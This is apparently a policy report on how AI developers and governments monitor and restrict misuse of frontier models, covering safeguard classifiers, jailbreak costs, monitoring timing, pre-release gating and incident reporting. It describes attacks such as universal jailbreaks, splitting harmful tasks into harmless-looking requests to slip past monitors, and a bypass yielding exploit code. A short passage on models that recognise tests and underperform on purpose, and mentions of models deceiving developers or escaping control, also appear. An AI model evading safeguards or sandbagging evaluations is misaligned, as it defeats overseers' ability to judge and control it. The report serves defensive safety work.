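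The 2026 design looks best, but its gain in cost is much clearer than its gain in security. The evidence that it is harder to defeat is weaker than the table suggests. At the 2025 rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and questions between some of the tests. Experts working outside the reward scheme found ways to defeat the third design across all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

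Other companies' safeguards vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", which FAR.AI defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same several hundred thousand automated prompts against each model. It found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

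Those two results show that good safeguards are achievable, and FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that another company already uses. But a government or a successful criminal gang could easily afford $14,000. The prices also assume little effort by the attacker. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

### Blocking an answer or checking afterwards

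To block an answer, a monitoring system has to assess it before it is finished. Anthropic's classifiers score the text in batches as the model writes it, and a flag stops the rest of the answer. Monitoring after the fact can use the whole conversation, a slower model and comparisons across several accounts, but the user already has the answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classifies monitoring as detection and escalation more than direct risk reduction, because its value depends on timely intervention.

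The choice should depend on how the harm happens. If a single answer could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, only blocking is fast enough. But blocking would not have stopped the fake dating profiles that Anthropic found in April 2026, because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. A company that faces both kinds of misuse therefore needs both types of monitoring.

Monitoring software can also respond in ways that fall between blocking a request and doing nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes mechanisms that "respond proportionally to detected concerns" among its members' options. For example, when a classifier detects a restricted biology question to Claude Fable 5, software passes the question to the less capable Claude Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, so a false positive does less damage. But the protection depends on the weaker model's limits,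 and Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for pox virus research in about an hour.

Timing becomes more complicated with agents, because the harm may come dozens of steps after the first request. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users, agents and software tools. In one group of tests, a user split a harmful task into three to 13 innocent-looking requests. With thresholds that wrongly flagged up to 10% of harmless conversations, most set-ups caught 78% to 96% of the harmful ones.

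Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came at a useful moment, after the agent first committed to something harmful but before it completed the task. The best set-up managed this in only half of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, usually because the agent had taken some preparatory step. Early flags are far better than late ones for prevention, but they leave reviewers with less evidence of what the user intended.

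The catch rates call for more caution than the timing. A 10% false-positive rate is 200 times Anthropic's 0.05%, and a monitor set to the lower rate would catch fewer harmful conversations. The comparison somewhat understates the monitors' performance, because Pramod and colleagues chose harmless conversations that resembled the harmful ones, and most real traffic doesn't. However, the simulated users did not adapt to the monitors, as real attackers would.

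### Work split into harmless-looking parts

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report gives a real example of the same problem. An Iranian user built malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran, using free accounts in 16 single-operator organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user presented the work as ordinary web development and spread it over many small sessions, though Anthropic doesn't say how much less. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian security units, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

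In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the divided tasks, while one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. When the work is spread over several conversations, the software has to keep a record for each account.

For example, suppose a classifier marks as slightly suspicious 5% of the requests in a disguised weapons project and 1% of ordinary requests. A single mark is almost no evidence of misuse. But if software examines any account with at least six marks on its record, then after 200 requests it will pick out the weapons project 94% of the time and an ordinary account 1.6% of the time. If the project spreads its 200 requests evenly across ten accounts that the company has not linked, the chance that any of them reaches six marks is about 0.3%. Linking accounts, for instance through shared payment details or internet addresses,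 therefore matters as much as the quality of the classifier.

A false-positive rate of 1.6% would still be far too high for automatic bans. A company with a million innocent customers would ban 16,000 of them. The rate could be higher for some professions, because a security tester or a toxicologist may be flagged as often as a criminal. A suspicious record justifies review by a stronger model or a person, but not closing the account without that review.

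### When nobody notices that a check is off

The largest known failure of automated monitoring was caused by a setting, not by clever attackers. The setting left Anthropic's biological classifiers off for 133 million contractor exchanges. It also stopped the logging, so the missing flags looked the same as an absence of misuse, and nobody noticed for eleven months.

Anthropic's later search of the transcripts found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse. That was partly luck, because many of the firms that supplied the contractors screened them poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms, as The Next Web reports.

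The discovery also led Anthropic to conclude that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. Its previous risk report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The blogger thezvi says that if he heard someone had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that the person had used a route the classifiers didn't cover instead of defeating them.

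An alarm for this is simple to build. The contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day. If the classifiers had refused one in 2,000, as in the later trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would have refused about 200 a day, and a day with no refusals should have triggered an alert. A company can also compare the number of exchanges its models answer with the number its classifiers score, and investigate any difference. Or it can send a test request that the classifiers should flag through every route to the model each hour, and page an engineer if no flag appears. The alarm should run separately from the classifiers so that one wrong setting can't disable both.

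### Measuring the checks and updating them

An alarm shows that a classifier is running, but not that it works. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies disclose what fraction of known bad behaviour their monitors flag, how often they raise false alarms and who reviews the results. The proposal covers companies' own use of AI, but the same figures would be just as useful for judging how well monitors detect misuse by customers. UK AISI has outlined a "safety case", a structured argument that safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a level set in advance. A developer would struggle to make that argument without knowing what fraction of misuse its monitors miss.

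Software is easier to test than human reviewers, because a company can run thousands of trials overnight. If a classifier catches all of 3,000 planted cases, the company can be 95% confident that its miss rate for cases of that kind is below about 0.1%. This result doesn't apply to methods the testers didn't think of, so the company has to keep adding new cases.

How quickly a company can update a classifier depends on its type. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) distinguishes classifiers trained for one task from general models that follow written instructions. An engineer can change written instructions in an afternoon, while a trained classifier needs new examples, retraining and testing. A company could use a general model with new instructions as a stopgap while it prepares a trained classifier. Some trained classifiers can also detect kinds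 of harm that were not in their training data, which helps when a new kind of misuse appears.

A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a developer has to fit a new probe for every release. Fitting one is probably quick, since Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training examples, and using more did not improve the result.

Rewriting the rules takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks revising one classifier's constitution, consulting experts, producing new examples, retraining and testing. That leaves little spare time when the company releases a new model every eight weeks or so. Anthropic managed by launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then allowing more of them as the classifier improved. The alternative, it says, was to delay the whole model by weeks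 or months. Starting broad means that slow human work restricts customers rather than endangering potential victims, which seems the right priority when a mistake could be catastrophic.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that using a monitor's output to train a model may make the monitor less reliable. The model may learn to avoid whatever the monitor detects while still behaving badly.

### Privacy and stored conversations

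Full coverage means software examines every customer's questions, including those about illness, debt or a failing marriage. Pramod and colleagues call monitoring "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Most people would probably mind this less than having an employee read their messages, particularly if no action follows. But a company that can retrain a classifier to detect questions about explosives could also retrain it to detect political dissent, and a government might order it to. Anthropic's threat report describes a contractor in China who used Claude to score news articles by political sensitivity and to catalogue dissidents, so the technology can do this. Publishing the list of subjects the classifiers cover would make such a change harder to hide.

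Memory also requires keeping transcripts, and Anthropic could check the contractors' exchanges afterwards only because it still had them. It is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which is less than a third of the 15 weeks in which Russian freelancers worked on their drone swarm.

Companies could reduce the conflict by storing different kinds of data for different periods. Scores and account links take up little space and reveal much less than the conversations, so a company might keep them for a year and delete the text of unflagged conversations after 30 days. The company would keep most of its ability to notice a slow build-up, but it could no longer run a new classifier over the deleted conversations to find what the old one had missed. Customers with a strong reason for confidentiality, such as law firms, could run the checks on their own systems and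 send only serious flags to the developer, though the developer would then have to trust them to keep the checks on.

### The cost to biologists and security researchers

Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked many people who only wanted to understand a blood test. An update in August 2026 reduced biology-related transfers to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally detects dangerous requests, but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them than the old one did. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

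That is a serious loss, because dangerous and useful research overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. No classifier can separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones if the wording is the same, because the difference lies in who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

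*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) therefore proposes giving verified users specialist answers that models refuse to give others. Anthropic has begun to do this with its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. This is better than one rule for everyone, but it does not fully solve the dilemma. The people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, and some reached Claude through resellers who concealed them. Verification has to establish who is using the account as well as who opened it, and a genuine scientist may still be working on something dangerous.

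Security research has the same difficulty. Testers who look for weaknesses with a company's permission ask much the same questions as criminals, and a good professional record does not reliably tell them apart. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Because permission is easier to check than character, a tester could give the AI developer proof that a system's owner has agreed to the test, and receive fuller help for that system only.

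### Sharing what one company learns

FAR.AI's results show that a company's own monitoring is not enough, because someone whom Claude refuses can try a model that costs $58 to defeat. When weapons developers had also used other companies' models, Anthropic shared its findings with those companies so that they could act too.

Hash matching works well across companies, but fraudsters and malware writers seldom phrase a request the same way twice. Companies would therefore have to share other information, such as internet addresses, payment details, malware samples and descriptions of methods. They can usually do this without handing over conversations. But if one company wrongly bans a researcher, that researcher could lose access to every leading model within a day. Any company that shares a ban should therefore also have to share its reversal, and recipients should treat the first report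 as a reason to review the account, not as proof of misuse.

### Which decisions should stay with people?

Software should act before a person reviews the case when delay is dangerous and a mistake is easy to undo. If the action is hard to reverse, or the decision depends on facts outside the conversation, a person should decide first.

| Decision | Who should act first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an answer or send the question to a weaker model | Software | The answer takes seconds, and an innocent user loses little |
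| Pause an account or an agent | Software, with human review within hours | A pause limits the harm while a person investigates |
| Close an account permanently | Software if the evidence is unmistakable, otherwise a person | The customer may depend on the service |
| Report a user to the police as a danger to others | A person | The report can't be withdrawn, and context matters |
| Decide an appeal | A person | The software has already given its answer |
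| Choose what to prohibit and how many false positives to accept | People | These are judgements about values |

The second row matters most for speed. A temporary pause lets the system act while the harm is happening, without waiting for a human reviewer, but leaves the final decision to a person. This works only if someone reviews the case within hours, because without prompt review the pause becomes a ban that no person decided on.

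Appeals would also improve the classifiers. Each successful appeal identifies a false positive that developers can use as a training example, and a sudden rise in successful appeals after an update would suggest a fault in the update. Users seldom appeal a single blocked answer, so a company would learn more by letting them report a mistaken refusal with one click and having people read a random sample of the reports. Some reports would come from people probing for weaknesses, so staff should read the conversations before developers use them for retraining.

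## What would gating models before release require?

If a company studies a model for a month before release, it can fit probes, rewrite rules and brief reviewers before any customer can misuse the model. Pre-release gating therefore directly addresses the fourth premise, that reviewers and rules adapt too slowly to new models. People still have to recognise danger, but they look for it in the model instead of in users' conversations, and the company doesn't release the model until they have finished.

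### The parts of a gate

A gate has five parts:

1. A capability threshold, which states what a model must be able to do before special precautions apply.
2. A test that can detect whether the model has reached the threshold.
3. Enough time and access for testers to run the test properly.
4. Someone with the authority to refuse or postpone release.
5. Conditions that the company must meet before release.

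Suppose the threshold is breaking into a simulated company network without human help, and a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten. Testers who have time for only ten attempts have a 35% chance of seeing them all fail (0.9¹⁰). With 30 attempts, the chance falls to 4%. A criminal who can try a hundred times will almost certainly succeed at least once, so testers who run only a few attempts may pass a model that is dangerous in practice.

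Gating would require someone with the power to refuse release, because otherwise the test result is only advice. It would also require conditions under which a model could be released. For example, a company might have to add a classifier that blocks the most dangerous requests, or release the model first to people who defend computer systems. Without such conditions, gating would become a ban on every model that is good at finding security flaws, and the people who repair those flaws couldn't use those models either.

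### Who runs the gates today?

AI companies mostly run their own release gates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level requires. At the highest level for hacking, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI still released it, because the framework requires stronger safeguards at that level but does not forbid release. The policy is reasonable, but OpenAI sets the levels, judges the safeguards and earns money from the release.

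President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days.

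The executive order's review period lasts up to 30 days, with no minimum, and comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Lawyers often describe it as a review before public release, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) do in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The two releases happen together if a model goes straight to the public, but they can be months apart if the release is staged. The agencies cannot refuse a release, because the order expressly creates no power to require a licence or permit. The classified test covers hacking but not biology.

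The White House settled the framework with AI companies in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Outsiders know about it largely from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase. It limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires the model to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release. The companies could not scan or photograph the final document, so they are relying on memory, according to Axios.

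Keeping the tests secret helps because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to do well or badly on it. But the threshold for review is classified too, and officials share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer may not learn until late that its model needs a review. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, though adding an assessor would take time.

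The government's main testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already evaluates models before release. Gizmodo reported in June that a White House directive had weakened it.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers more kinds of danger. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to define levels of risk in advance and test their most capable models for risks involving weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They normally have to involve outside evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office before release, but don't have to wait for its approval.

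Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside two of the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

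METR had tried this kind of access earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The report was about misaligned agents, but the same access would help people who test for misuse. An evaluator who already works inside the company can start learning about a model long before its release. However, METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner has a regulator who can act on them.

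| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold? | Who tests? | Who can refuse release beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company | The company and testers it invites | The company |
| US executive order | The NSA's director | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, following the code | The company, normally with outside evaluators | The company |
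| Embedded evaluators | They set none | Outside staff with continuing access | The company |

The last column is the main gap. Anthropic has supported filling it, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In the United States, a compulsory gate would probably need an Act of Congress. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the current arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The label is fair in one respect, because companies now know that if they ignore officials' concerns, officials can act after release, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

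### How Anthropic released Claude Mythos

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a company withholding a model because of what people might do with it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), and criminals could have used it to find more.

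Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so they could look for flaws and repair them. It also published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without a commercial release.

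A staged release makes misuse easier for reviewers to recognise. About 50 known organisations, working mostly on software they own or maintain, should produce far fewer flags that are hard to judge than millions of unknown users would, and a reviewer who is unsure can call the organisation's security team. But unapproved users can still get in, as data-labelling contractors did with Mythos Preview.

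Deciding who gets access is also partly political. The European Commission did not confirm an agreement on access to Mythos until 1 June, according to PPC Land (2026), although the model had caused concern in Brussels since April.

Anthropic spent the interval building safeguards. According to ITPro, it experimented with ways to reduce the hacking abilities of a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, then tried new safeguards on it. In the month before the public release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its staff, the American government, the UK's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

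On 9 June, less than three months after the preview, Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two versions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers).

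For hacking, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only harmless material. According to Fortune (2026), early data showed that at most 5% of Fable sessions had any request handed to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that some of the blocked requests would be benign.

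Three days after the release, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary programming work.

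Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the bypass down, though it reports that CAISI's researchers also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, so the conditions for release were incomplete. Anthropic and others, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. A single prompt that was already circulating online and let a beginner attack many kinds of system would score high on all four.

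Regulators could also use such a scale before release, by blocking any model with a known jailbreak above an agreed score. Testers would then need early access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic promised the government this access in June.

### How many models would be under review at once?

A review process that works for one model may not work for a steady stream of them. The average number of models under review equals the release rate multiplied by the review time. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. If each had needed a 30-day review, about 2.4 would have been under review at once, on average (4 ÷ 49 × 30). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least six models in the same seven weeks, which would have put the average at about 3.7 or more.

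| Review time | Google alone | All three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 days | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 90 days | 7.3 | 11 |

If each review occupied 15 specialists full-time, the three companies would need about 55 specialists for 30-day reviews and 165 for 90-day reviews. A government or a group of rich companies could pay that many people, though finding them might be hard. Fewer might be enough if only the strongest models needed review. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share an underlying model, so they would need only one set of capability tests. But testers need some spare capacity, because companies tend to release models close together and a model that fails has to be reviewed again.

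With enough testers, a gate delays each model but doesn't lower the release rate after the initial delay. At Google's autumn rate, a company would release about 30 models a year. A 30-day gate would cut that to about 27 in the first year. After that, the company would release about 30 a year again, each a month later than without the gate.

With too few testers, either releases are delayed or reviews get shorter. A team that reviews two models at once can complete about 24 thirty-day reviews a year, so Google's queue would grow by five or six models annually. To keep up, the team would have to shorten each review to about 24 days. A team that reviews one model at a time would have 12 days for each, or six if the release rate doubled.

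### Why testers run out of time

In July 2026, some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they already had only days to study a model, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they finish. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames their dependence on companies that grant access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side".

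To see the effect of such a cap, suppose testers give a model 40 hacking tasks and 30 attempts at each, and each attempt uses 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI set in its own tests. The test would take 3 billion tokens. At Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, that would cost between $75,000 and $375,000, a small sum for a frontier developer but a large one for many nonprofits. If the connection carried 20 million tokens an hour, the test would also take more than six days of nonstop running, and one setup mistake could use up the whole review period.

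Good tests are expensive to create as well. Many models now score so highly on routine cyber tests that the results barely distinguish them, and Amin Karbasi of Cisco suspects that some companies train on the tests. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder test around serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws could cost $1 million to $2 million. It might not stay useful for long, since a responsible buyer would want the software's makers to fix the flaws.

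Models also increasingly recognise when people are testing them. This matters most in tests of whether a model will misbehave on its own, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. In misuse tests, a model might refuse a question that it would answer for a real customer, or do a dangerous task badly on purpose, and testers would then underestimate how much it could help criminals. Testers can make their questions resemble real traffic, or retrain a copy of the model to cooperate and see what it can do. Neither method proves that the model has no hidden ability, and retraining requires deeper access than most outside testers get.

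Users will find things that testers missed, however thorough the tests are. Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour trying to defeat its safeguards on the first day. That adds up to 10,000 hours, which may be more than Fable 5's testers managed in several weeks. Better scaffolds can also make an unchanged model more capable months after it has passed. A company can partly make up for this by widening access in steps, with a new test at each step, and by deciding in advance which discoveries would make it restrict the model to a smaller group again. It can't withdraw help that users have already received, so testing before the first release still has to catch the worst dangers.

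### Harm before the release date

Gating models before release also can't prevent harm that happens earlier, as the Hugging Face breach did, during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model will do damage during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training.

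Such a gate might work by saving a copy of the model at set points, running a short test in a tightly closed environment, and letting training continue only if the results and security were acceptable. Outside testers would get to know the model gradually, which would ease the rush before release. But the last stages of training can change a model's abilities considerably, so the finished version would still need testing. That may be why US officials asked for near-final models.

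Hobbhahn's argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, so the release date remains an important barrier against ordinary criminals. But thieves, contractors and employees may reach a model months before the public. A gate during training would help against them mainly by requiring stronger security as soon as a model is dangerous enough to be worth stealing. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has called for greater visibility into companies' internal use of models, according to the institute.

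Testers also have to choose between realism and containment. A model that attacks a toy network inside a sealed computer can do little harm, but the result is weak evidence of what it could do to real networks. One frontier company suggested to Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws to test itself on. That would be easy and realistic, but it would mean testing the model on other people's systems. Chan thinks that tighter containment and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

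### What does waiting cost?

Worries about competition have already weakened American plans for reviewing models before release. President Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May, but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

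A month's delay matters a good deal to a company that waits alone. If Anthropic alone had waited 30 days to release Claude Opus 5.5, the model would have shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for less than two weeks instead of about six. If every developer waits a month, their order stays the same and every model reaches the public a month later. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a month's progress is a little over one point on the index.

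The competition argument is therefore mainly an argument for common rules. Under a voluntary scheme, a careful company loses sales to a careless one. The companies at the August White House meeting agreed to the framework, as Fortune (2026) reports, but a developer abroad has no reason to join. How much that weakens a gate depends on how far behind the foreign developer is. If it needs six months to match a dangerous ability, a 30-day delay at home still gives defenders five months to use the better model before the foreign developer catches up.

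Delay also hurts people with good uses for a model. Hayes and colleagues warn that businesses that rely on frontier models may have to wait for new abilities. A month's wait could be dangerous for a hospital that wants to find security flaws in its own network. Early access for defenders is a good answer if it reaches enough of them. The executive order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so the maintainer of a small but widely used program can't know how to qualify.

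A fixed number of days is a poor measure of whether defenders are ready. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, which people still had to check and repair. The executive order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. A release condition such as "owners have repaired 90% of the most serious flaws" would tie the delay to defenders' readiness. It would also need a time limit, or one slow software company could delay the release for everyone.

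### Should companies agree on a limit?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limits over time, and a company could exceed a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If every leading company kept to such limits, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

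The proposal needs a measure that companies can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it allows very different models to be compared on one scale, provided that everyone uses the same text and adjusts for differences in how models divide it into tokens.

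Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expects that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep making its models more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

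Kaplan's objection is a strong argument against using perplexity alone to decide whether to release a model, but perplexity could still help decide when to test one. Developers track how well a model predicts text throughout the first stage of training, so a fall in perplexity below an agreed figure could trigger a review with almost no extra work. Testers would then have to measure the model's hacking and biology abilities directly, and do so again after reinforcement learning, when perplexity is no longer of much use as a warning.

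## How quickly can governments step in?

Officials can respond to misuse of a deployed model only if they know about it, and the developer usually knows first. American states and the European Union have therefore started by requiring companies to report serious incidents. Some members of the US Congress also want to let officials suspend a model in an emergency.

### Reporting deadlines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign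 it. Developers of the most capable models who don't sign must still report serious incidents under the AI Act "without undue delay".

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Signatories with the most capable models |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
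| What | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | Serious incidents involving the model |
| How soon | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| When the deadline starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
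| What the authority can do | Review the report and pass it to other officials | The same | Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing |

The two state laws do not cover most of the misuse that companies describe in their threat reports. A critical safety incident includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge would not qualify. A billion-dollar hack might not qualify either if a criminal closely directed the AI, because the criminal would be providing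 the human oversight.

The other kinds of critical safety incident are model theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Of these, only deception can occur before anyone is harmed. The 24-hour rule is therefore mainly useful when a disaster has begun and more people are in danger.

New York's wording makes it harder for companies to delay reporting. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign. If a company counted discovery from the end of such an investigation, it could report to California 25 days after the investigation began. In New York, the 72 hours would start once the company had enough facts for a reasonable belief, which might be on the first or second day.

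A reporting deadline doesn't start until someone notices the misuse. Anthropic took about three months to notice the first break-in by its models during security tests. Those break-ins may not have met the legal definition, but after a similar 90-day delay, a report would be due by day 105 under a 15-day deadline and by day 93 under a 72-hour deadline.

Even prompt reports are slow compared with a cyber intrusion. Attackers using Claude took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours. New York's reporting deadline is about 24 times as long, and California's is about 120 times as long. Neither state sets a deadline for officials to read the report. A report might still help later victims of a month-long campaign if officials pass on a warning quickly.

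Reports are more useful for learning and accountability. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and New York must do so from 2028. Because the definition is so narrow, these summaries may contain little. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million a year. New York's maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

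### Two emergency bills and a leaked draft

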